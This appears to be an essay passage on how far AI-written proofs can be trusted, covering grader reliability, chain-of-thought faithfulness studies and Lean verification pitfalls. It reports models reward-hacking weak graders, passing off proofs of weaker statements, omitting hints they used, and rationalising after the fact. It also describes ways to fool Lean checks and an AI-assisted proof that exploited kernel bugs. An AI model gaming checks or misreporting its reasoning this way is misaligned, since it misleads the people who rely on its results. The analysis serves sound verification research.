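The success rates above apply to proofs that nobody had chosen or written to please the grader, and a pass means less when somebody has. If a grader passes 10% of flawed proofs and its errors are independent, a model that can't prove a theorem can write 16 flawed attempts and have an 81% chance that at least one passes. A reader who sees only the attempt that passed learns very little from the grade. If the grader always misses the same kind of error, a model that finds that error once can reuse it to pass.

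Choosing the best of several attempts can still be worthwhile. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used ProofGrader to pick one per problem. Human experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best proof in each set and 2.48 for the picks of a simple pass/fail grader. Selection worked because ProofGrader had good reference material and the sets usually contained a better proof.

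A grader's errors matter much more in training, because the model learns from thousands of its grades. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model must turn six digits into six pairs of digits, but the grader checks only the last pair. An answer with only the last pair right earns the same reward as a perfect answer, so training doesn't favor the perfect one.

Real graders have less obvious gaps, but models learn to exploit them too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and checked their progress with a panel of stronger graders. With a weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger grader, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time before training, the two scores stayed close together. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports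 an experiment in which a model's answers increasingly claimed to meet the marking criteria while leaving out the derivation those criteria required. The grader could still give these answers high scores.

A grader can also accept a proof that is valid but proves a different statement. *QED* (2026) reports that models sometimes strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved a special case, and presented the result as a proof of the original theorem. A grader that checks only whether each step follows would miss this, so it also has to compare the statement proved with the one asked for.

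Ma and colleagues report that other researchers have already used ProofGrader's scoring method as the reward for training a small model to write olympiad proofs. High scores from that method are therefore weak evidence that this model writes good proofs, although the method may still work well on proofs by others. An auditor should use a grader that played no part in training the model or choosing the proof, preferably one from a different model family.

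### What a pass supports

The reliability of a passing grade also depends on how often the writer's proofs are sound. As a grader on AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 passed 78.9% of sound proofs and 26.7% of flawed ones. At these rates, if 90% of a writer's proofs are sound, about 96% of those that pass will be sound. If only 20% are sound, the figure falls to about 42%. An auditor therefore needs a rough estimate of how often the model that wrote the proof produces sound proofs for problems of similar difficulty.

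If the grader is reliable and the writer is dependable, a pass is good evidence that the written argument is valid. A valid argument establishes its conclusion, so the answer is not lucky in the sense of being unsupported. But the grader sees only the written proof, and would rightly give a correct one full marks however the model reached the answer. The model may have recalled or guessed the answer and then written the proof, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it had partly added the numbers another way.

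## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A grader can judge from the text whether a proof is valid, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that its steps led the model to the answer. Two models could write the same proof even if only one of them used those steps to reach the answer.

Suppose a model has seen the triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm so often that it recalls the perimeter as soon as it reads the question, and only then writes out the derivation. This proof is valid but unfaithful, because the model already had its answer. An accurate record of a guess is faithful but doesn't prove the answer. Ren and colleagues found a model that guessed the solution would be small. It may have described accurately how it got its answer, but finding one candidate that fits doesn't rule out others.

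Barez and colleagues set out three requirements for faithful reasoning. First, every step has to matter. A step is irrelevant if the model would give the same answer with that step replaced by its opposite. Second, the answer has to depend on the written steps, not on a hidden cause. Third, the reasoning has to include every important cause of the answer, but it doesn't have to describe every internal calculation.

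### Illogical steps in Putnam solutions

Sometimes the text itself gives reason to doubt that it is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) studied six models' solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They chose problems whose answers are hard to guess. Three of the models were "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

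Arcuschin and colleagues kept only the solutions with correct answers. An AI judge picked out the steps each written argument depended on, then answered eight yes/no questions about each of those steps. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand, looking for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as if nothing were wrong.

One problem is to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, found a solution for n = 1. For larger n, its key step was to test a single set of values, a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2 with n = 2, which failed. The model then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found that there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, but the text contains no such examination.

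A real proof is short. If n is at least 3, b must be even, because the other two terms are even. Then 3bⁿ is divisible by 8, which forces a, and then c, to be even. Halving all three numbers gives a smaller solution, and positive integers can't be halved forever. For n = 2, a similar argument shows that all three numbers are divisible by 3.

Thinking models took these shortcuts less often than non-thinking models, by 17.1 percentage points, or 18.7 points when a newer judge repeated the work. Memorised solutions can't be the whole explanation, because the shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. When the models retried the affected problems, they took a shortcut 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% overall, so the shortcuts weren't random slips.

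These solutions are plainly invalid, but the evidence that they are unfaithful is less direct. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed the strongest models their own illogical steps in a new conversation, the models classified them as illogical. This suggests that the models had not relied on those steps. But people also spot sincere mistakes when they reread their own work. Claude may have in fact generalised from one failed case, and then its text would be wrong only about how carefully it had looked. To find out what caused an answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

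### Planting a hint

One method is to add a hint that could affect the answer and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues suggest adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle problem. A model might copy the wrong total into its last step without mentioning where it came from. If the model gives a different answer without the hint, the hint influenced it, and a complete account of its reasoning would include that.

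*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out a hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on whether the hint is right. When Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct answer recalled from training is more like a helpful hint, so these results suggest that a model would seldom mention having recalled it.

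Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incomplete accounts of reasoning for unfaithful ones. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When allowed to generate more text, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why models leave hints out. A model that needs to convert 66666 from hexadecimal to decimal may have to write out the conversion, because it will use the result, 419,430, later on. A hint isn't an intermediate result, so the model has no need to write it down. Leaving it out also fits mathematical convention, since a mathematician who hears the answer from a colleague and then proves it doesn't normally mention the conversation in the proof.

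Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them, but mainly when the hints are easy to use. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* measured how often models followed a simple hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often they gave the same answer without any hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. Models followed more complex hints little more often than chance agreement would explain.

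### Changing the steps

Researchers can also alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* in 2023. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that models in their tests ignored the written reasoning on many tasks. It also describes another early experiment, in which some GPT models still solved arithmetic word problems after a researcher had changed a number in the working by up to 3.

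Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether this depends on difficulty. They took problems that a model had solved correctly and proceeded as follows:

1. They changed one step in the model's reasoning, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7.
2. They deleted everything after that step.
3. They made the model continue from the altered text.
4. They checked whether it still reached the right answer.

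Changing a number in the written working led Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on grade-school word problems, but 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic with several steps. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%. Both models seem to need their written working for the harder problems but not for the easy ones.

The contrast is less general than those figures suggest. When Jia and Mu inserted a misleading remark instead of a wrong number into the harder arithmetic, the error rate was only 18.6%. Changing numbers in logic and counting problems also had much less effect. The 64.5% figure therefore applies to cases where the next calculation uses the altered number directly.

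A model may also ignore an altered step because it is careful. If someone hands a good student a page with 12² = 154 on it, the student may use 144 and carry on. That doesn't show that the student's own written steps play no part in reaching an answer. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason recovered from altered steps much more often than Gemma did on two of the three test sets, and it often appeared to notice the error. More basically, Jia and Mu note that their test measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

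Deleting steps from larger models' reasoning gives similar results on easy tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, on grade-school mathematics and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. Some models trained specifically to reason depended on their steps considerably more.

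### Finding the answer before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, its internal activity may show signs of this. Researchers can look for these signs with a probe, a small program trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from that activity. Mang and colleagues looked for an early answer in a rougher way, using only a model's outputs to list its 64 most likely answers.

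Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five small models on four kinds of question with two possible answers. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes applied just before the reasoning began scored above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on that task, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%.

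A probe might pick up something that only accompanies the answer. To test this, while a model was writing, Cox and colleagues strengthened or weakened the signal the probe had found. This reversed the model's answer in more than half of cases. In some of the new explanations, the model invented facts that supported the wrong answer. In others, it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. An early commitment to an answer can therefore shape the argument for it, although the same intervention had little effect on a model trained to reason.

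Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes can also detect when a model is rationalising a hinted answer, even before it writes any reasoning and even when the text doesn't make this obvious.

Larger reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at successive points in their reasoning. They used a probe to predict the final answer, or interrupted the model and made it answer. They also had another model judge whether the written reasoning so far had reached a conclusion.

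On a general-knowledge test, the probe could predict the answer long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at much the same rate in DeepSeek R1. Boppana and colleagues measure the gap between those rates with a score that is close to zero when the reasoning is genuine:

| Model | General knowledge | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
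| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

GPT-OSS still had a sizeable gap on the science questions. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident also cut up to 30% of the text on those questions, with similar accuracy, so some reasoning on hard questions is unnecessary too. But all these questions were multiple choice, and a probe that picks one of four letters couldn't predict the contents of a proof.

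### Following the computation

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the model's computation itself. They identify features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as a particular number, and map how these features influence one another and the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what the method revealed about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

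When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers saw two paths working at once. One estimated the size of the sum and the other worked out its last digit. The model, however, had said that it carried the one.

A harder problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't easily calculate this cosine internally. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then wrote its working as if 0.8 had led to 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755, which gives an answer of about 3.78. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's working changed to match them. Without a suggestion, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it.

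The same method can show that reasoning is faithful. When the model had to compute the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, the intermediate step its written working used.

This is more direct evidence than a hint test or a probe provides, but it covers very little mathematics. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the model may have done a calculation that the researchers didn't see. People needed a few hours to understand the result even for prompts of a few dozen words. An auditor couldn't yet do the same for a proof of several pages.

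### Are hard problems safer?

The corruption and probing experiments suggest that written reasoning is more faithful on problems that a model can't solve without it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests treating written reasoning more as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan than as a story about how it thinks. This could help explain the experimental results, because a model that needs the scratchpad has to do at least some of its reasoning there.

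The hint study appears to contradict this, because Anthropic found that models were on average less likely to acknowledge a hint when the question was harder. But the hint gave those models another source for the answer. A model has little choice but to work through a hard problem in writing unless a hint lets it skip that work, and a hint saves more work on harder problems.

If that is right, a hard problem is a safeguard only when the answer isn't already available. The answer to a famous Olympiad problem may be hard to work out but easy to recall, and it would then act like a hint. What counts as hard also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that, on the same questions, larger models' answers were generally easier to predict at the start of the reasoning. As models improve, they may be able to answer more problems without relying on the reasoning they write.

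### What an unfaithful proof costs

A valid proof still establishes its theorem if the model began with the answer and invented the derivation afterwards, but the derivation is then a less reliable basis for predicting how the model will do on the next problem. For example, Wu and colleagues' Qwen model completed from memory a question about how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The derivation amounts to counting the divisors of 24 other than 1, which gives 7. A model that uses this method should also be able to find the answer for 2³⁶, which is 8. We have less reason to expect this of a model that recalled the answer. Similarly, someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying digits might trust it with 30-digit numbers, although its real method may not work for numbers that long.

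An auditor can test such predictions directly by changing the problem, which takes much less work than tracing circuits. Asking the model to mark which steps it guessed, as Ren and colleagues did, takes even less work, but the marks are part of the text and may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

Unfaithful reasoning isn't a reliable sign that an answer is wrong. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how far each step depended on earlier text that it didn't logically need. On mathematical and other multi-step problems, they found only weak or inconsistent links between this kind of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. It was more closely related to the model's uncertainty.

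Explanationists hold that knowing something means believing it because it is true. A reader who follows a valid proof meets this standard, since they believe the theorem because of the steps that make it true. The reader's knowledge therefore doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

Whether the model itself knows the answer is a separate question, if it makes sense to credit a model with beliefs. In the cosine problem, the model took its answer from the user's suggestion and would have said 4 whatever the true value was, so 4 could have been correct only by luck. A recalled theorem may be better connected to the truth, because somebody proved it and the model learned it from a text that recorded the result. That connection can exist even when the written proof doesn't show how the model reached its answer. An accurate record of a guess, on the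 other hand, can reveal that the answer has no such connection.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that judging an AI system's understanding requires not only a link to the facts but also a "basing relation", meaning that the system's explanation must be connected in the right way to what it does. In his experiments on making computer programs run faster, models often chose changes that worked but misidentified why they worked. On this view, a model that recalls a theorem and then writes a valid proof doesn't thereby show that it understands the theorem. The case for understanding would be stronger if the model would have withdrawn its answer had the proof failed, because the proof would then help explain why the model kept the answer.

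Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. A valid mathematical proof does certify its conclusion, but only for someone who can check it. If a proof is too long to check, a reader might instead rely on the model's good record with similar arguments. That record is weaker support if those arguments did not produce the model's earlier answers.

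## What does a formal check in Lean establish?

When a proof is too long for a reader to check, Lean's kernel can check a formal version instead. The kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules, so if the kernel works correctly, any proof it accepts is valid. The proved statement may still differ from the theorem its author claims, because someone has to write that theorem in Lean's language and may do so incorrectly.

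### A one-line theorem

The pseudonymous author Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a complete theorem and proof in one line:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The theorem is named `demo_honest`, its formal statement comes after the colon, and its proof comes after `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. To accept it, the kernel has to confirm that both sides of the equation are the same number. Lean defines addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. Applying the second rule twice and the first rule once turns 2 + 2 into 4, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would get 4 on one side and 5 on the other, and would reject the proof.

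Longer proofs use earlier results. Suppose `h` is a proof that n × n ≥ n for every natural number n, and the theorem to prove is 5 × 5 ≥ 5. Then `h 5` is a proof of the theorem. The kernel checks it by replacing n with 5 in the statement of `h` and comparing the result with the theorem. It would reject `h 4`, which proves 4 × 4 ≥ 4, a true statement but not the theorem. People rarely write every step in this detail. They use commands called tactics to generate the steps, which the kernel then checks.

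A guess alone can't pass a formal check in Lean. The model that guessed the answer to the Olympiad's functional equation would have had to prove that its pair satisfies the equation for every n and that no other pair does. It tested the pair at n = 1 and asserted that there were no others, which proves neither claim. The model could still guess the pair, because Lean's kernel checks the proof regardless of where the formula came from, but it would also need a derivation.

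A rejection tells us less, because a sound argument can fail if the code that expresses it contains a mistake.

### Placeholders and added axioms

Authors can leave gaps in a Lean proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows this with the theorem that 2 = 2, using `sorry` as its proof. This removes 2 = 2 from the goals Lean displays as still to prove. The placeholder closes any goal, true or false, so an author can work on one part of a long proof and return to the rest later. Lean prints a warning, but the file still compiles.

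An author can also add an axiom, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and derive theorems from it. The kernel accepts these derivations because the conclusions do follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem assumes, including any use of `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when an author groups objects into classes, equivalent objects give the same class.
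- `Classical.choice`: one can choose a member of any collection that isn't empty.

A formal proof therefore shows that a theorem follows from these axioms and Lean's logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales discusses whether that logic is trustworthy. He cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate between this kind of logic and ordinary set theory plus some extra assumptions about very large sets.

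The list of axioms a proof uses can change even when the theorem doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line proof about even numbers that used two of the three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, because the newer version found a different proof of a routine fact. An auditor should therefore worry about an axiom outside the standard three, but not about a change in which of the three a proof uses.

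Listing the axioms exposes only some tricks. Sonny wrote seven tiny files that Lean reports as successfully built, though only one contains an honest proof. The axiom list exposes two of the other six. Another skips the kernel, so running the kernel separately catches it. The remaining three use misleading definitions and pass every automatic check, so only someone who reads the definitions would notice the problem.

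### 722 papers at once

Reading every line of a large formal proof is no longer practical. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. When AI translates ordinary mathematics into formal code, researchers call it autoformalisation.

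On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that the papers claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI says the results took an average of three hours of model work each, according to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the roughly 400 papers without it. That is less than 1%, but the figure includes only errors that someone has found. Lean's kernel is good at catching sign errors, because a formula with the wrong sign doesn't match the one that the next step needs.

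DeMillo and Lipton call the release "industrial pollution" and argue that mathematicians don't have enough attention to separate the good papers from the bad. Formal checking can reduce some of this work because nobody has to look for a false step in a proof that the kernel has accepted, though somebody still has to check what that proof establishes.

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks four questions about a proof checked in Lean: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. When he wrote, nobody had yet answered all four for many of the October papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

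### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake like this causes little harm, because the author will discover it when every attempt at a proof fails.

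A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one deliberately, using Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 up is the sum of two odd primes, p and q. Nobody needs subtraction to say this, since p + q = n is enough. Karazoupis instead required

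(p + q) − n = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic the two equations are equivalent. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0 and not −14. The second equation therefore says only that p + q is no larger than n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even n from 6 up:

| Target n | 6 − n, ordinary arithmetic | 6 − n, natural numbers in Lean | Primes that do add up to n |
|---|---|---|---|
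| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 + 3 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | 3 + 5 |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | 7 + 13 |
| 100 | −94 | 0 | 3 + 97 |

The formal proof gives the pair (3, 3) for every target and uses the fact that 6 − n is 0 whenever n is at least 6. It contains no `sorry` and no new axioms, and "prime" has its usual meaning. All six kernel checks correctly accepted it, because the statement as written is true. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even targets with exact arithmetic, and it failed for every target except the number 6.

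If Goldbach's conjecture is true, anyone who announced it based on this proof would be right by luck, because the formal proof, though valid, does not support the conjecture.

A reader who knows how Lean subtracts would spot the problem at once. Karazoupis is more concerned about a weakness like this in one definition among millions of lines. Reading the code also isn't always enough, because the effect of truncated subtraction depends on the mathematics. For example, truncation does no harm in the functional equation, which has the term f(n+1) − g(n+1). The left side of the equation is a sum of two positive numbers, so it is at least 2. The right side is the difference plus 1, so the difference must be at least 1 and Lean never truncates it.

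Some statements need thousands of lines of definitions. According to Buzzard, a proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group appears in a known list. About 5,600 lines define the terms in that statement, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

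Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If a definition had wrongly left a group out of the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But this argument only applies to mistakes that make a statement harder to prove. A definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, as the truncated subtraction did for Goldbach, and the proof would still succeed.

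Experts usually need to read only a small part of the text. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured ten results with Lean proofs that OpenAI had published in August. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes. But the statements contained 218 new definitions, so readers couldn't rely on ones that the community had already vetted. Four weeks later, experts were still disputing whether one of the ten formal statements meant what OpenAI said it did.

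Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that had Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. In one paper, the claimed result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could assume that it did.

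This also happens in small projects. When the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

Even when a formal statement matches the written one, the proofs may differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that a formal proof published by OpenAI doesn't follow the written proof.

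### Does the code compile?

Compiling means that Lean processes every file and reports no errors. This can be hard to check when there is a lot of code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because a Lean file can contain programs that delete files.

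Lean code that compiles under one release may not compile under a later one. Two of Artificial Wasteland's files stopped compiling under the newest Lean release, although the mathematics in them was unchanged. The auditor therefore needs to know which version of Lean the author used.

Lean files with placeholders or added axioms still compile, so a successful build doesn't establish that a theorem has been proved. Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a reader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks beside a short, nonsensical proof. The bug was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel, and the axiom list showed that the proof relied on an extra axiom.

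How strictly an auditor should check Lean code depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious attempts to mislead. An auditor may not know which kind an AI system has produced if its training rewarded accepted proofs, so the stricter checks make sense.

### Does the code prove that statement?

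A reader may have approved a statement that isn't quite the one the code proves. A file elsewhere in a large project could change the meaning of a symbol or define "prime" so that 1 counts as prime. The final theorem would then look right but mean something else.

A tool called Comparator guards against this. Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, explains how to set it up:

1. Someone the reader trusts writes a short challenge file. It states the theorem and can use `sorry` in place of a proof.
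2. The author supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name.
3. The auditor lists the permitted axioms, normally the standard three.
4. Comparator checks that the two statements are the same, definitions included, and that the solution uses only those axioms. It also has the kernel check the proof.

The reader then needs to examine only the challenge file and the definitions it uses, however long the solution is. But if the challenge file is wrong, Comparator will check the solution against the wrong statement. This is why Karazoupis's version of the Goldbach conjecture passed Comparator's online edition.

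### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The remaining danger is that the kernel accepts an invalid proof, as it did in July 2026. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, describes the case in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The case involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof", made with the help of AI, which contained no placeholders. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no valid proof. Anything follows from `False`, so the same trick could also have proved the conjecture. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

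The bug was in how Lean's kernel checked nested definitions. An author can define a new type of object by listing the ways to construct one. The definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when each tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler form. If the definition had a parameter that none of the constructions used, the translation dropped it, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. An author could therefore put a badly formed expression there and use it to prove `False`.

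Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, so an author could reach the bug only by writing code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Someone writing an honest proof was therefore very unlikely to exploit the bug by accident. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator did not protect against the bug.

People often run a second kernel as a safeguard, but Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language. That version checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which an expression in the proof exploited. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

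In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an invalid proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compares using one to towing a spare car that breaks down whenever the first one does. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and that up-to-date copies of both would have rejected it. Against Paulson's generalisation, he also points out that an AI system specialised in security found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

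Checking a proof with a second kernel protects well against accidental errors, because two separately written programs seldom go wrong in the same place. It protects less well against someone who can study both programs and search for an invalid proof that both accept.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, including some with proofs of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with four kernels besides the official one. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. De Moura warns that the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have bugs. Because the same bug is unlikely to affect versions in two languages, Breitner used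 AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure.

This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. The circularity would matter only if that proof had triggered a kernel bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

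### The four questions for the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis put all these methods to use. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code containing a proof he had produced with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. Alpöge published a four-page note but no written proof. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so it mattered that people outside the company did the checking.

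The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof and answered Buzzard's questions one by one.

**The statement.** Alpöge used Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. There, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The first exception removes the "trivial" zeros, −2, −4, −6 and so on. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and n = 0 gives −2. The second exception removes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must return something for every input, and the exception ensures that the value Mathlib returns there can't affect the statement.

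Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before the proof. So nobody could have weakened the statement to suit Alpöge's argument.

A later result is further evidence that the statement isn't too weak. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of every n above 5,040 add up to less than a certain multiple of n ln ln n. A reader who finds the zeta function hard to judge can examine this simpler statement instead. If Mathlib's definition had contained a loophole like the one in Karazoupis's version of Goldbach, it would probably have been too weak to imply Robin's inequality.

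Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got identical copies of the exported proof, a file the kernels can read. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology documented his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, and that the theorem used only the three standard axioms.

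To check which theorem had been proved, the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Comparator and a comparison tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

**The kernels.** By 22 November, Sutherland's and Maier's accounts listed these results:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | All 175,187 compiled files | Accepted |
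| lean4lean | All 175,187 compiled files | Accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| nanoda | The exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | The exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | The exported proof | Accepted |

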